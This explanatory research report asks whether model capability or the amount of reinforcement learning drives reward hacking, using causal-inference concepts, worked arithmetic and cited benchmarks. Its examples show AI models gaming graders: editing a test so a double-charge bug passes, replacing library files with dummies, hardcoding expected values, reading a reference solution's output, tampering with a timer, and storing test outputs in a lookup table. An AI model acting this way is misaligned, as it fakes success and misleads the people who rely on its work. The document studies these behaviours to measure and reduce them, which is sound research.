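# Separating model capability from reinforcement learning intensity as causes of reward hacking

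## Reward hacking and why its two suspected causes are hard to tell apart

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an AI model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in its grader instead of doing the intended task. The grader is whatever assigns the score in training or testing, such as a suite of unit tests, an answer checker, a learned reward model, or another language model acting as a judge. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes a change from earlier cases, in which narrow systems stumbled on odd ways to collect points. In the year before the post, large language models (the text predictors behind chatbots and coding assistants) had begun to reason about how they would be scored and to cheat in several planned steps.

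Newer language models tend to be more capable than older ones and to have had more reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes behaviour more likely when a grader scores it highly. A change in reward hacking between models therefore has at least two possible causes, and they have different remedies.

### How a model learns from a grader

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, and its average prediction error is its pretraining loss. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers before applying RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced these stages on a small scale with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines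 of play, and ran RL on chess puzzles. During RL, a model received a reward of 1 if every move it played matched the solution, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning it wrote before moving was not rewarded. RL that rewards only the final result is called outcome-based RL.

In the basic algorithm in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and the grader scores each one. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update, within a cap. The update makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each of the four has an advantage of about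 1.7.

How an attempt earned its score does not affect its advantage. Suppose the problem is too hard for the model, 15 attempts fail honestly, and the sixteenth passes by a trick. The trick then has an advantage of nearly 4, more than twice that of each honest success in the easier case. If none of the 16 attempts contains the trick, there is nothing to reinforce. Whether training reinforces an exploit therefore depends heavily on the starting exploit probability, the chance that the model tries that exploit in one attempt before RL begins. If this probability is one in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts has less than a 2% chance of containing the exploit, but in a run over a thousand problems the exploit will appear in about 16 groups, even if the probability never rises during the run.

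### A passing score and a broken program

Suppose a coding model is asked to fix a payment function that charges a customer twice whenever a payment is retried. The repository contains a test that retries a payment and expects one charge. The model changes the test to expect two charges, so every test passes but the function still charges the customer twice.

The proxy reward is the score the grader gives, in this case 1. The true reward is the score that a faultless measure of the intended goal would give, in this case 0. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as *r\**(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*), where *r\** is the true reward and *r̃* the proxy reward for a prompt *x* and an output *y*. The gap is 0 for an honest repair and −1 for the edited test. The survey describes hacking as what happens when optimization moves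 probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. It also cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimizing the proxy must lower the expected true reward. If a model could never fix the payment bug and learns to edit the test, its true reward stays at 0, so the stricter definition would not count this as hacking, though anyone measuring how often models cheat would want to count it.

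Real cases closely resemble the invented one. The LessWrong post describes an OpenAI training run in which a model had to fix a code base after a reorganization. The model hit an error involving Pandas, a data-analysis library, and wrote a dummy version of Pandas to get past it. It then replaced 19 other files with dummies, until all the tests passed. In another case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a script. It made the script seven times faster, but when it found that further changes broke some numerical tests, it typed the expected values into the code.

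Unit tests are only one source of the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also lists user ratings, which are a proxy for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores, which are a proxy for competence.

### The two explanations

According to the capability explanation, a better model finds and carries out exploits that a weaker one cannot. Hacks often take skill. The evaluation organization METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a scoring script ran a reference solution before running o3's program. o3 wrote a program that fetched the reference solution's output from memory and returned it. The program crashed on a type error, which o3 fixed on the next try. o3 later tampered with the clock that timed the run. A model that could not read the scoring script or fix the crash would have failed the task instead of hacking it.

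The LessWrong post argues from such cases that many recent hacks were beyond the ability of any model from before 2024, however inclined it was to hack. It predicts that the rate of difficult hacks will jump once models are capable enough to carry them out, but leaves open how further capability affects the rate. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides some direct evidence that a minimum level of capability is needed. The group fine-tuned four open models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit to see whether they would find other types. The smallest, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, failed to find many kinds of hack even after fine-tuning, and the researchers judged it not capable enough to study further.

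The other explanation is RL intensity. More optimization against a flawed grader reinforces exploits in any model that happens to find them. The post gives two ways this could happen. First, if graders are wrong on some fraction of training tasks, models will hack those tasks, training will reward it, and the habit may carry over to new tasks after release. Second, RL can instill general traits that could lead to hacking. It can make a model persistent, inventive, willing to try a long shot when it has no better option, and attentive to how its work will be scored. Those traits also help with honest work, so RL with a flawless grader might produce them too. The post raises but does not answer the question of whether RL on perfect reward signals would still increase hacking.

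The paper's main evidence for the RL explanation is that nearly all of its examples came from models with extensive RL training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the examples are striking cases rather than a representative sample. The models with the most RL training were also among the most capable of their day, so the same examples support the capability explanation equally well.

RL against a flawed grader is also not sufficient by itself to cause reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a test environment with an exploitable reward, and only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit it during RL. When the researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed hacking, models that began RL with hacking rates near zero generally learned the exploit within 100 steps, although Llama 3.1 8B never did. What a model has seen before RL can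 evidently matter as much as the RL itself, and this is a third variable that changes from one model generation to the next. Capability and RL may also interact, so that their combined effect is much larger than the effect of either alone.

### Why the two rise together

An ideal comparison would use two models that differ in capability but had identical RL, or two equally capable models that had different RL. Successive commercial models almost never allow such a comparison, because developers change pretraining, the amount of RL, the kinds of task and the graders all at once. The amount of RL here means how much a model has been optimized against a grader, whether measured in training steps, attempts sampled, compute, or distance moved from the starting model.

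The compute used for RL has grown steeply. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Post-training, which includes RL, rose from 5% of the two companies' compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. The companies' total compute also grew, so the absolute increase in post-training compute is larger than elevenfold. For individual models, Khatri and colleagues estimate that RL compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Public information on the subject remains scarce, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out.

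The training recipe changed as well. In Lambert's chronology, the standard method of 2022 and 2023 was RL against a reward model that had learned from human comparisons. Developers added rewards from automatic checkers in 2024, large-scale RL for reasoning became central in 2025, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Language models now do much of the grading where no automatic check exists. Tasks have also grown longer. On one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and a single turn for a problem in mathematics or science. A model with 249 turns in a code repository has many chances to hack that a model answering a mathematics question in one turn lacks, such as editing a test file. The kind of task alone could therefore increase hacking without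 any change in the model's tendencies.

The two causes also tend to increase together for an economic reason. Shen and colleagues found that as a fixed compute budget for pretraining and RL gets larger, the best share to spend on RL grows. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, it rose from 5% to 32%. A developer with more money who follows this finding will therefore produce a better-pretrained model and also use a larger proportion of RL. The same study found that RL improves performance faster in models with more pretraining, both in chess and in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, so giving two models the same number of RL steps does not ensure that RL affects them equally.

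Pretraining and RL do not always increase together. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI spent less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it had shifted its effort to post-training. This does not separate the two suspected causes, because RL also increases capability. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major capability gains of the preceding months to growing RL compute. Initial capability, what the model can do before the RL under study begins, is independent of that RL, but final capability, what it can do afterwards, is not. The amount of RL is therefore a confounder for the claim that final capability causes hacking. A confounder is a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, and RL makes the model more capable and may also encourage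 hacking independently of capability.

The coding company Cursor's published accounts of how it trained successive models illustrate the difficulty. *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the later model also started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from a particular point in its training) as its predecessor. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and made the tasks harder as the run went on, and the model found "increasingly sophisticated workarounds". In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor describes the hacking as a consequence of creating synthetic tasks on a large scale, and in the next sentence ties it to the model's becoming more adept. Both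 explanations may well be right, but one training run cannot show how much each factor contributed, even with pretraining held fixed.

Starting from an ordinary public model does not easily avoid the problem either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), an experimental study of hacking, uses two small models from late 2024, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, because RL with automatic checkers became a standard part of post-training soon afterwards. In a newer model, RL from post-training could hide or increase the hacking that an experiment is meant to produce.

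### What hangs on the answer

If RL against weak graders causes reward hacking, developers can fix the problem by changing how they train. *We need to RL less*, a forum post that takes this view, attributes hacking to RL on tasks at the very edge of a model's competence. It proposes easier tasks, which the model would pass in perhaps four tries on average, along with environments that are harder to hack and closer monitoring for cheating during training. These measures would cost money and might reduce performance, but they would work for both strong and weak models. They would be less effective if the general traits that RL teaches are enough to produce hacking, since better graders would not remove those traits.

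If greater capability itself causes reward hacking, the same training recipe becomes riskier with each stronger model. A grader gives the same score to many outputs, some good and some bad. A flaw that no current model can exploit does no harm, and a developer may conclude from the lack of reward hacking that the grader is sound. The next model may exploit the flaw early in training. Safety results from one generation would therefore be weak evidence about the next, and graders would have to improve at least as fast as the models they score.

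Greater capability could also reduce reward hacking, because a model that can do the task has less need to cheat. The arithmetic of RL supports this idea. If 12 of 16 attempts solve a problem honestly and one passes by a trick, the trick's advantage is about 0.5, an eighth of what it would be if every honest attempt had failed, and each honest solution is reinforced just as strongly as the trick. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found smaller reward hacking gaps in stronger models, though the gap never reached zero. Those models also differed in their RL, so the trend can't be attributed to capability alone. Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The LessWrong post notes that many hacks follow failed attempts at an honest solution, but raises the question of how often models hack tasks they can solve.

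Developers may not see this benefit, however. Once a model solves most of its training problems, it learns little more from them, so Cursor then selected and created harder ones. A stronger model training on harder problems can get stuck as often as a weaker model did on easier ones, and it is better able to cheat when it does.

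## Stating the causal question

The claim that capability causes reward hacking is too vague to test. "Capability" could mean what a model can do before RL or after it, and the claim doesn't specify how much RL the compared models have had. A testable version specifies an outcome, a change in one cause, and what is held constant while that cause changes. The outcome here is the exploit rate, the share of attempts in which evaluators find the model using an exploit.

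### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from variable A to variable B means that changing A would change B even if every other variable in the diagram stayed the same.

Pretraining and any fine-tuning before RL determine initial capability. An arrow runs from initial capability to final capability, since a model that starts strong usually ends strong. RL has one arrow to final capability, because it teaches skills, and another to the model's disposition to exploit, which is how readily it uses exploits it can carry out. Final capability and disposition both affect the exploit rate.

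Grader strength, task difficulty and safety training also affect the exploit rate. Grader strength, meaning how rarely the grader accepts work that does not meet the intended goal, affects how many exploits are available for RL to reinforce in training and for the finished model to use in testing. Task difficulty also matters in both training and testing, because a model that can't do a task honestly has more to gain from cheating. Safety training acts mainly on disposition. Pretraining and early fine-tuning also need an arrow to disposition, since a small share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data changed what RL later reinforced in *Countdown-Code*. The developer's budget has arrows to both pretraining and RL, which is one reason the two grow together across released models.

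*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an experiment that separated final capability from disposition. The researchers ran RL against a flawed reward that was open to three kinds of exploit, and repeatedly probed how well the model could reason about each kind. The probe scores rose 12 to 17 steps before the matching behaviour did. When the researchers switched to the true reward, hacking fell but the probe score did not measurably fall, and hacking returned quickly when they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later. RL had evidently taught the model a skill that it kept while hardly using it. Final capability can therefore include knowledge of exploits that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

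There is also a theoretical argument that capability is a cause of reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent with a fixed, imperfect objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. It proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent produces catastrophic results if it is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The agent always picks whatever maximizes its proxy reward, so the theory has no separate variable for the amount of RL. The theory supports the claim that capability makes a given disposition more dangerous, but it doesn't explain how a model acquires that disposition.

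### Four quantities

Let *E*(*c*, *r*) be the exploit rate that would result from giving an amount *r* of RL to a model with initial capability *c*, holding the tasks, graders and safety training fixed. Let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be lower and higher initial capability, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ be small and large amounts of RL.

The effect of initial capability at a fixed amount of RL is *E*(*c*₁, *r*) − *E*(*c*₀, *r*). A developer who plans to apply an existing RL recipe to a better pretrained model needs this number. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of changing one cause while setting another to a chosen value. The experimenter must set the amount of RL because, if a developer adds more RL in response to a better starting model, the change in the exploit rate reflects both causes. The effect may also depend on the amount of RL, so a study that reports it should state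 that amount.

The total effect of RL on a fixed starting model is *E*(*c*, *r*₁) − *E*(*c*, *r*₀). It covers every way RL changes the exploit rate, including by increasing the model's final capability. A developer deciding whether to double the length of a training run needs to know the total effect, but has little use for knowing which of these ways produced it.

Defining the effect of RL at equal final capability requires a third term, *m*, for the level at which the experimenter sets final capability. The effect is then *E*(*c*, *r*₁, *m*) − *E*(*c*, *r*₀, *m*). This difference excludes any effect RL has by making the model more capable, so it mostly reflects the change in disposition.

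The interaction, *E*(*c*₁, *r*₁) − *E*(*c*₁, *r*₀) − *E*(*c*₀, *r*₁) + *E*(*c*₀, *r*₀), is the amount by which RL's effect on the more capable model exceeds its effect on the less capable one. Swapping the roles of capability and RL gives the same number.

### Why "hold capability fixed and vary RL" is ambiguous

Holding capability fixed while varying RL could mean either of two experiments. The first fixes initial capability by training copies of one checkpoint for different lengths of time, which gives the total effect of RL. The second fixes final capability by comparing models that received different amounts of RL but have equal benchmark scores after training.

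The second reading needs more care than it usually gets, because a direct effect can be defined in several ways. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the statistician's work, explains that these definitions share the intuition that the outcome would differ if one cause changed and another "remained unchanged". They differ in what remaining unchanged means. Under one definition, the experimenter sets final capability to a chosen level in every model. Under another, called the natural direct effect, the heavily trained model keeps the final capability it would have had with little RL. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) attributes this second definition to Judea Pearl. Both definitions require some way of changing final capability other than the RL under study, such as fine-tuning the lightly trained model on correct solutions until its score catches up.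 Comparing models that happen to have the same score does not change any model's capability, and it can go wrong in two ways.

Controlling for a model's final skill can lead to what *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls over-control. Suppose RL increases hacking mainly by making models skilled enough to tamper with a test script. Among models of equal final skill, the amount of RL will then seem to matter little, even though less RL would have prevented most of the hacking. A researcher who wants only RL's effect on the disposition to hack may accept this, but cannot report the result as RL's total effect.

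The other is collider bias, which can make even the estimate for disposition wrong. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with an imagined trial of civics lessons meant to raise voter turnout. A researcher compares only students whose political interest is low at the end. Students who are still uninterested after the lessons are unusually hard to reach and, in the example, disproportionately poor. Uninterested students who had no lessons include many who would have become interested if they had taken them. The treated group may then vote less than the untreated group even if the lessons did no harm.

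The same thing can happen with models. Suppose a model scores 40 on a benchmark and has an exploit rate of 2%. Heavy RL adds 20 points to the score and 4 percentage points to the exploit rate. Pretraining on a lot of code also adds 20 points, but it adds 6 percentage points to the exploit rate because the model has seen many test scripts. A researcher who matches models at a score of 60 will compare a model with heavy RL and little code, which exploits 6% of the time, with a model with little RL and a lot of code, which exploits 8% of the time. RL will appear to reduce the exploit rate by 2 percentage points when it increases it by 4.

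Assigning RL at random would not remove this error. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) gives the general condition for the error, which is that the treatment affects the matching variable and something else influences both that variable and the outcome. Treatment and outcome can then be correlated among the matched cases even if the treatment changes nobody's outcome. Adjusting for the share of code would help if the researcher knew it, but in the example, models with the same share of code but different amounts of RL never have the same final score, so no matches would remain.

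Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can have any size and either direction. Conditioning on something that the treatment could have changed is also a common mistake, found in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) concludes that a comparison matched on such a variable generally has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves the variable unchanged. Developers use RL to change capability, so this exception is unlikely to apply here.

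Matching on final capability can still answer a descriptive question. A customer choosing between two models with equal scores may want to know whether the one with more RL cheats more often, whatever the reason. For a causal claim, matching on initial capability is safer because the RL under study cannot affect it.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose that experimenters train a small model and a large model, each with little RL and with much RL, and measure these invented exploit rates:

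| | Little RL | Much RL |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1% | 4% |
| Large model | 2% | 16% |

The exploit rate is 15 points higher for the large model with much RL than for the small model with little RL. Greater capability alone adds 1 point, and more RL alone adds 3. The other 11 points (16 − 4 − 2 + 1) are the interaction, which appears only when a model has both greater capability and more RL.

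In the table, the share of the rise due to capability depends on whether the experimenters enlarge the model or add RL first. If they enlarge the model first, capability accounts for 1 point and RL for 14. If they add RL first, RL accounts for 3 points and capability for 12. Capability's share is therefore 7% in the first order and 80% in the second. Averaging the two orders gives capability 6.5 points and RL 8.5, but this splits the interaction in half, and the measurements don't justify an equal split.

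Asking how much hacking would disappear without each cause doesn't help either. Going back to the small model would remove 12 of the 15 points, or 80%, and going back to little RL would remove 14, or 93%. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because either change removes the 11 points that need both causes. Two labs could therefore read the table correctly and still disagree, with one reporting that capability explains most of the increase and the other that RL does.

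The size of an interaction, and even its sign, depends on the scale used to measure it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only, and 4.5% with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, because the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3 percentage points. It is negative on the multiplicative scale, because smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, which would give a factor of about 52 together, but the actual factor was 41.

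In the invented table, the interaction is positive on both scales, since doubling for capability and quadrupling for RL would give only 8%, half the actual 16%. If the last cell were 8%, the multiplicative interaction would vanish, but an additive interaction of 3 points would remain. If it were 5%, the additive interaction would vanish and the multiplicative one would be negative. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both causes have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so readers learn very little from a study that reports only that capability and RL interact.

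For practical decisions, the additive scale is usually the better choice because it counts cases. VanderWeele and Knol note that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though asbestos raises nonsmokers' risk by a larger ratio. In the table, cutting RL from much to little prevents 14 hacks per 100 attempts by the large model and 3 per 100 by the small one. However, exploit rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits the interaction the additive scale can show. If much RL raises both models' exploit rates to 99%, the interaction will be about zero or negative, whatever the mechanism. An experiment therefore needs amounts of RL that leave the exploit rate room to rise.

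Real models show signs of an interaction. In *Countdown-Code*, the same fine-tuning and RL raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's exploit rate from 4% to 41% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training environment, while Qwen3-8B reached 17%. The comparison shows that the effect of RL depends on the starting model, but not which feature matters, because the models differ in their training data and earlier post-training as well as in capability.

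### Discovery: why an interaction is likely

RL cannot reinforce an exploit that never occurs. Let *p* be the starting exploit probability and *N* the number of attempts in the run. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same until the exploit first appears, the chance that no attempt contains it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

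A run of 100,000 attempts is realistic even for a small experiment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each of 400 steps in their coding runs, or 102,400 per run. With *N* = 100,000, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing. If the starting probability is one in 100,000, the chance is 63%, and at one in a thousand the exploit is practically certain to appear.

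When *pN* is well below 1, the formula is approximately *pN*. If capability raises *p* and more RL raises *N*, their effects multiply, which produces an additive interaction. Suppose *p* is one in a million for a small model and one in 100,000 for a large one. With 10,000 attempts, the small model has a 1% chance of ever producing the exploit and the large model has a 10% chance. With 100,000 attempts, the chances are 10% and 63%. The chance rises 62 points from the lowest figure to the highest. Capability alone and RL alone each contribute less than 9 of those points, and their interaction contributes 45.

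Capability and RL should interact most strongly for exploits that a strong model tries occasionally and a weak one hardly ever. The interaction should be weaker for exploits that neither model could ever produce, and for those that both models try as often as once in a hundred attempts, since these will appear in any run of reasonable length whichever model is trained.

This is hard to test directly because very small probabilities take many attempts to measure. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million attempts with no exploits, 30 times as many attempts as in the training run. In a separate project, EleutherAI tried a method that needs fewer attempts on GPT-OSS-20b while fine-tuning it on exploits. The researchers inserted snippets of reasoning that made exploits more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those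 snippets unprompted. At the earliest checkpoints, most of the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000.

Factors other than capability also affect *p*. Qwen models in EleutherAI's RL experiments learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks, so changing the prompt can raise *p* without changing the model. Early exploits may also take little cunning. In the GPT-OSS project, 35 of the 56 exploits found at one early checkpoint followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and seemed accidental. Later exploits were generally more complicated. Capability probably affects *p* more for complicated exploits than for ones a model can find by accident.

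### Growth: how capability can speed hacking up or slow it down

After an exploit appears, its spread depends on how much better it scores than honest work. An idealised model, not fitted to any real training run, illustrates this relationship.

Suppose the exploit always scores 1, and honest attempts pass at a fixed rate *q*, so that their average score is *q*. At each step, the update multiplies the probability of exploiting by *e*^*η* and the probability of an honest attempt by *e*^(*ηq*), then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The constant *η* (eta) sets the size of the step. The odds of exploiting, the probability of an exploit divided by the probability of an honest attempt, therefore grow by a factor of *e*^(*η*(1 − *q*)) per step. Their logarithm, the log-odds, rises by *η*(1 − *q*). An exploit that starts at probability *p* reaches one half after

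ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / (*η*(1 − *q*)) steps.

With *p* = 0.001 and *η* = 0.1, this takes about 86 steps if honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and about 690 steps if they pass 90%.

Greater capability can speed up hacking by raising *p* and slow it down by raising *q*. A stronger model than the one that needs 86 steps might start with an exploit probability ten times as high, at 0.01. If its honest pass rate is still 20%, its exploit probability reaches one half in 57 steps. If its pass rate is 50%, it needs 92 steps, so the gain in honest skill slightly more than cancels the tenfold increase in *p*. The number of steps depends on *p* only through its logarithm, so a change in *q* can easily matter more after discovery.

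Growth also produces an interaction between capability and RL. With the pass rate at 20% for both models, the exploit rate after 20 steps of RL is 0.5% in the weaker model and 5% in the stronger one, and after 60 steps it is 11% and 55%. The gap between the models grows by about 40 points, which is the additive interaction. In log-odds there is no interaction, because capability and RL each add a fixed amount.

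For simplicity, the formula assumes that batches are large enough to eliminate chance, the exploit works on every task, *η* never changes, and no penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Real algorithms also differ in their details. For instance, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation reduces the gap between the 20% and 90% pass rates from eightfold to sixfold while exploits are rare.

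The most important assumption is that the honest pass rate never improves. If training could instead reinforce honest attempts only when they pass, exploits and honest successes would both score 1 and grow at the same rate, while honest failures would disappear. An exploit that started at 0.1% of attempts, against a 20% honest pass rate, would then level off at about 0.5%. The model therefore fits best where one trick works across many tasks but each honest solution is different, because RL then increases use of the trick faster than it improves the honest pass rate.

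Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training against a fixed, flawed grader more generally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they track the odds of a hack relative to a correct answer. Two terms determine whether these odds rise. The first is never negative and, other things equal, grows with the share of hacks among accepted answers, so hacking can reinforce itself, though a rare hack is reinforced only weakly at first. The second is positive if the updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, but it can be negative and large enough to stop the odds from rising. In their simulations, correctness rose throughout training when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. The same grader and learning rule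 can therefore increase or reduce correctness, depending on the starting model.

Experiments only partly match the idealised model. Without monitors, Wong and colleagues found hacking in 60% of runs on easier tasks and 100% on hard ones, with an average delay of about 70 steps on the easier ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that sampling more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, as the discovery formula implies, but that a model with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took longer to hack most of the time. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that hacking emerged quickly when the intended task was too hard for the model, but also when the model had already mastered it. In that experiment, the hack earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so unlike in the idealised model, doing the task well did not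 remove the incentive to hack.

The pass rate *q* depends on the tasks as well as the model, so "the same task difficulty" is ambiguous too. On the same tasks, a stronger model will usually have a higher *q* than a weaker one, so greater capability may delay hacking. If the developer gives the stronger model harder tasks to keep *q* at 20%, only the rise in *p* remains, and in the example hacking takes over in 57 steps instead of 86. The effect of initial capability can therefore change sign depending on whether the experimenter holds the tasks or the pass rate fixed.

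## Measuring reward hacking, capability and the amount of reinforcement learning

How researchers measure reward hacking, capability and the amount of RL can determine whether capability seems to increase or reduce hacking. On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller reward hacking gaps, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench*. Both results can be true because the two benchmarks count different things.

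### Reward hacking: gaps between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. A coding agent receives a written specification and visible tests that it can run while it works. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while one hidden test may combine all three. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests. The reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

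Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap was larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

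Some of these gaps came from blatant cheating. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same run, but the search software managing its attempts selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Such exploits were rare. More often, the gap arose because an agent wrote each feature separately and the pieces did not work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a 65-point gap with no apparent attempt to cheat.

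The gap therefore includes failures caused by lack of skill as well as deliberate cheating. Since visible scores were nearly the same for all models, ranking the models by gap nearly reverses their ranking by hidden score. The downward trend shows little more than that stronger models write better programs, and it could even hide an increase in cheating. Suppose a weak model never cheats but passes 95% of visible tests and 55% of hidden ones, a gap of 40 points. A strong model cheats outright on a tenth of its tasks, with a gap of 100 points on each, and has a gap of 10 points on the rest. Its average gap is 19 points, less than half the weak model's.

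One of the benchmark's experiments offers a way to distinguish the two. The researchers added tests of feature combinations to the visible set. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently handle the combinations once the tests rewarded it for doing so. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations too hard.

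A better-designed gap between visible and hidden test results can exclude most honest errors. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that worked only on the visible test data. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the visible test, so an agent could look up a user's past values instead of predicting new ones. The hidden data contained only new users. On the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap was 1.005 in runs that judge models labelled as hacking and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the difference in gaps does not independently confirm their labels. Among the runs not labelled as hacking, 72% did slightly worse on the hidden data, so a small positive gap is poor evidence of cheating.

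Hidden tests also miss some hacks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 passed both visible and hidden tests with a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. In other cases the model hardcoded answers to a few visible tests and failed the rest, so a filter that checked only passing programs would have missed these attempts.

### Reward hacking: impossible tasks, logged exploits and judges

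Zhong and colleagues created coding tasks that models could pass only by cheating. They used a language model to alter the tests in two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, for instance by changing an expected output from 2 to 3. They instructed the models being tested to follow the specification and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. On tasks made by altering one expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench, which uses repairs to real code repositories, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which uses self-contained programming problems.

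A model cannot pass an impossible task honestly, and its honest failures are not counted as cheating. However, pass rates undercount attempts to cheat, especially by less capable models, because a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tried. If two models each try to cheat on half the tasks, and 40% of one's attempts work but 90% of the other's do, their measured cheating rates will be 20% and 45%. Capability will seem to increase cheating, although both models try equally often. Recording attempts as well as passes would correct this.

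Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of one set of impossible tasks. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5's rate was 1% and o3's was 33%. A researcher who used only one prompt could have found the two models similar or very different, depending on the prompt.

Logging is the most direct measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) attached a simulated file system to text games and planted exploits in it. The single-player games had two exploits: a file containing the solution, and source code with a bug that let the player break the rules. Software recorded every use of an exploit, so the researchers did not need a judge. However, a log covers only the planted exploits and can't show why a model used one. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file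 out of curiosity, or trigger a bug by accident because it is not very capable.

A low logged hacking rate may also mean that the model never found the exploit. When the prompt gave the location of the solution file, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always used it. When they had to look for the file, they never used it, even if it was in the directory where they started. The measured rate also depends on the unit of counting. Roth and colleagues counted a series of consecutive games as hacked if the model hacked at least one of them. A model with an independent 10% chance of hacking each game would have a rate of 27% for series of three games and 65% for series of ten.

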